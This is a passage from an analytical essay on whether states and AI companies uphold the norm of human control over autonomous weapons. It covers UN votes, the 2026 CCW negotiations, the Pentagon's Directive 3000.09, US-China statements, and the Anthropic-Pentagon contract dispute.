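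Fedorov went further that July, shortly after losing his post. He told the New York Times that Ukraine was testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, though Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks had been reported. Kramer quotes Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, calling Russia's use of such drones "a risk for the whole world". Ukrainians still invoked the norm against such weapons to criticise Russia, even though their own side was testing the same kind.

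## Promises: what states and companies have accepted and refused

Diplomats in Geneva argued until half past four in the morning on 21 November 2026 over whether to "negotiate" rules on autonomous weapons or merely "elaborate" them. Such arguments are useful evidence of a norm's strength, because any government can easily promise human control, but the words it refuses to accept suggest which obligations it expects to constrain it.

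### Votes in the General Assembly

Parties to the CCW first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. Its eleven guiding principles of 2019 hold people responsible for decisions to use these weapons, but do not specify how much control that requires. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to agree on "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the result would be a treaty, a declaration or a set of optional guidelines.

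States that wanted faster progress also turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority but cannot bind its members. The Assembly's disarmament committee held the first vote on a resolution about these weapons in 2023, with 164 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining (CADE, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly passed a second resolution in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations*, 2024, which lists the countries). The vote in 2025 was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In 2026, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

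Support has barely changed in four years, although AI spread quickly through civilian life in that time. If everyday automation is weakening the norm, these votes do not show it.

The votes are a weak test, however, because the resolutions call for so little. Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the 2025 text only encouraged "further exchanges" and urged the CCW to finish its work with a view to negotiating later. Britain, Japan and South Korea neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained, yet all three resisted binding rules in November 2026, according to EU diplomats cited by Stanciuc.

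Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained in 2024, a few months before they recommended leaving the mine ban. Ukraine abstained too. All five border Russia, and fear of a stronger neighbour is a more plausible reason for their caution than familiarity with AI, since many states that voted in favour are also familiar with it.

Russia voted against the resolution in both 2023 and 2024. According to the United Nations record of the 2023 debate, it objected that the text would undermine the expert group in Geneva. Russia was defending a forum where it has a veto, and did not argue that machines should be free to choose whom to kill.

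### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Delegates discussed it the following week at a meeting recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the text "a monumental result". The text describes what makes a weapon autonomous, affirms that the law of war applies, calls for control and human judgement so that users comply with that law, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

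Russia, the United States, China and India accepted this text, so the main military powers now endorse in writing some form of human control. But the text is not binding, and its wording is loose. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a drone's search area and then loses contact with the drone could claim to control it indirectly.

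Several governments regretted what the group had left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil wanted references to whether a weapon is reliable and predictable and whether investigators can trace what it did. Panama wanted practical guidance on how to apply human judgement, and some mention of ethics. Without ethics, the text treats human control as a means of obeying the law of war, and excludes the human dignity objection, which would apply even to a weapon that broke no other rule.

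In January the draft still addressed whether a weapon could significantly change the limits of its own mission without human intervention, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). In September France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the draft. Without them, an officer could approve an attack on one kind of vehicle and the software could later add targets the officer had not approved.

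Delegates reached consensus on the text's wording but disagreed about whether it prohibits anything. France found "clear prohibitions" in it, Brazil said the group had diluted them, and Cuba said the group had eliminated them.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Pressure for a treaty grew before the CCW's review conference in November. In August the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. In its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations.

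Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates worked informally all week, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol, an addition to the CCW with the force of a treaty.

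The draft decision grew weaker over the week. Løvold (2026) followed the changes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
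| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority had given up the promise of a binding protocol before two o'clock, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Negotiating an instrument usually means bargaining over commitments that states will be expected to keep, whereas a group can elaborate voluntary guidelines, and the final wording allows either.

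Besides Russia, the EU diplomats named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the states that resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Countries such as Ireland and Brazil softened their position in the last hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

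Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it postponed the problem for two more years (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

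Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The new mandate is for an instrument itself rather than only elements of one, and the report is due in 2028 rather than after the five years the Americans wanted. But the campaigners are right that no state has to accept anything in 2028. Any party can still block the result, and states have not promised that it will prohibit or restrict any weapon. The outcome suggests that the main military powers will say they accept the norm of human control but will not yet let others define it.

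The majority could go ahead without them. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it if most parties agree. That takes 65 of the 128. Before the September cuts, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, one more than needed. Some of those states may be willing to negotiate alongside Russia and the United States but reluctant to do so over their objections.

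Rauf mentions another precedent, the Oslo Process, in which willing governments left the CCW and agreed a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. He expects the decision on whether to follow it to depend on what the next two years produce. South Africa wants negotiations but has warned against taking them outside the CCW. Singapore doubts that a treaty would be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. The mine ban partly answers Singapore's doubt, since it influenced American practice for years although the United States never joined. But that influence depended on mines having limited value to the American army, and the Pentagon values autonomy more highly.

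### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is flexible, though people often describe the directive as a promise to keep a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

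The directive works mainly by requiring senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The officials check, among other things, that developers have tested the weapon realistically, that it behaves as its commanders expect, and that a person can judge its use. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in a case of urgent military need.

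An unsupervised drone that hunts soldiers could therefore be permitted if officials approved it and its commander made a considered decision to launch it. This procedure does restrain careless development, and the Pentagon might have been tempted to abandon a rule that banned such drones outright. But because the procedure can be waived, it could be weakest in an emergency, which is when governments have given up other restraints on weapons.

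That standard was still in place in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, despite calls to redefine autonomous weapons. For companies that sell AI to the military, a change in the Pentagon's contracts mattered more than the debate over definitions.

### Nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen talks

Human control over nuclear weapons is the easiest version of the norm for rival powers to accept. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and neither country had announced a plan to let software launch a missile. Still, two governments that rarely discuss their nuclear forces had publicly accepted the same limit.

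A year later the United States and Russia opposed a UN resolution that asked for human control over nuclear decisions. The disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Yet in 2022 the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised to keep people in control of those decisions. The American vote is consistent with that promise if the United States accepts the principle but does not want other states supervising how it runs its arsenal.

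In November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

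That agreement would reach far beyond nuclear weapons, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Without a text, neither side can hold the other to it, and even Bessent's version does not define involvement, which could mean as little as an officer launching a drone. Still, the remark suggests that an American official expected credit for announcing such a promise, which would be odd if the norm no longer mattered.

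### Companies between the office and the battlefield

AI companies are a more direct link between civilian automation and war than public opinion is. The same model can summarise documents for an insurance office and intelligence for an army. The companies' terms of use, which have loosened since 2024, may be the only thing that keeps such a model out of a weapon.

Google's pledge had been among the strictest. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition.

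Other companies had already moved towards military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, though it still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. That November Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In December OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

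These changes came as chatbots were becoming ordinary, so the timing fits the worry about everyday automation. But the companies' stated reasons fit the rival explanation better, because they cited national security and competition with other states, not a public grown comfortable with machine decisions. Military contracts are also lucrative, which is a reason companies are less likely to give publicly.

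Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, also worked with the Pentagon but sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work on security grounds.

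Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than that of most campaigners. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. His position resembles that of people who oppose the weapons because of what they might do, and his stated reason for refusing would disappear if the models became reliable enough.

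A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no wish to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The government objected that a private supplier wanted to decide which lawful actions the armed forces could take. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. But the government was also refusing to put in a contract a limit that it said it already observed.

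Courts have split over the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

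Neither ruling decided whether a machine may choose whom to kill, but the second makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on the norm. A supplier that does insist can also be replaced by a competitor. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI says the contract bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It is unclear how much that clause forbids, because the department's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement rather than control.

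The people who build these systems have often been less accommodating than their employers. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Few people work more closely with AI, yet this familiarity had evidently not made them indifferent to its use in weapons. But they were a self-selected minority, and companies can replace staff who refuse such work.

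### What the objectors object to

Most governments that resist a treaty accept the norm in some form. At the September meeting, Russia called human control an important way to ensure that armies obey the law of war, but said that states should choose the "forms and methods of such control" themselves and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. The American delegate praised the group's work on human judgement, then asked for several more years to clarify existing law and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Both countries dispute how the norm applies and who may enforce it, but not whether it is valid.

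A government can also support a prohibition so narrow that it gives up nothing useful. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that combine five features: they are lethal, run without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army has little use for a weapon it can neither aim nor stop. The ban would not cover a drone that picks out soldiers accurately or one that its operator can recall.

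Russia also claimed in its statement that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and could reduce harm in war. This comes close to a more radical argument, Anderson and Waxman's suggestion that people may one day think it immoral to withhold such weapons, which would challenge the norm itself. So far Russia has made the claim while endorsing human control, and its conduct in Ukraine makes it an unpersuasive advocate.

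In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International named Russia, the United States and India among the main opponents of negotiations. All three explained their positions in September, but only India brought up civilian technology. It asked that future rules not impede legitimate research or the peaceful use of emerging technologies, and that states avoid "stigmatization" of these technologies.

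Rusk and McNamara cited the civilian use of tear gas to excuse its military use, whereas India fears that a military rule will hamper civilian industry. A treaty could meet that concern by regulating the purpose of the software, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemicals. None of the three governments suggested that machines may choose targets because they already drive cars or approve loans. Formal speeches would not reveal whether diplomats have grown used to automation without noticing, but they do show that governments do not yet regard everyday automation as an argument they can use in public.
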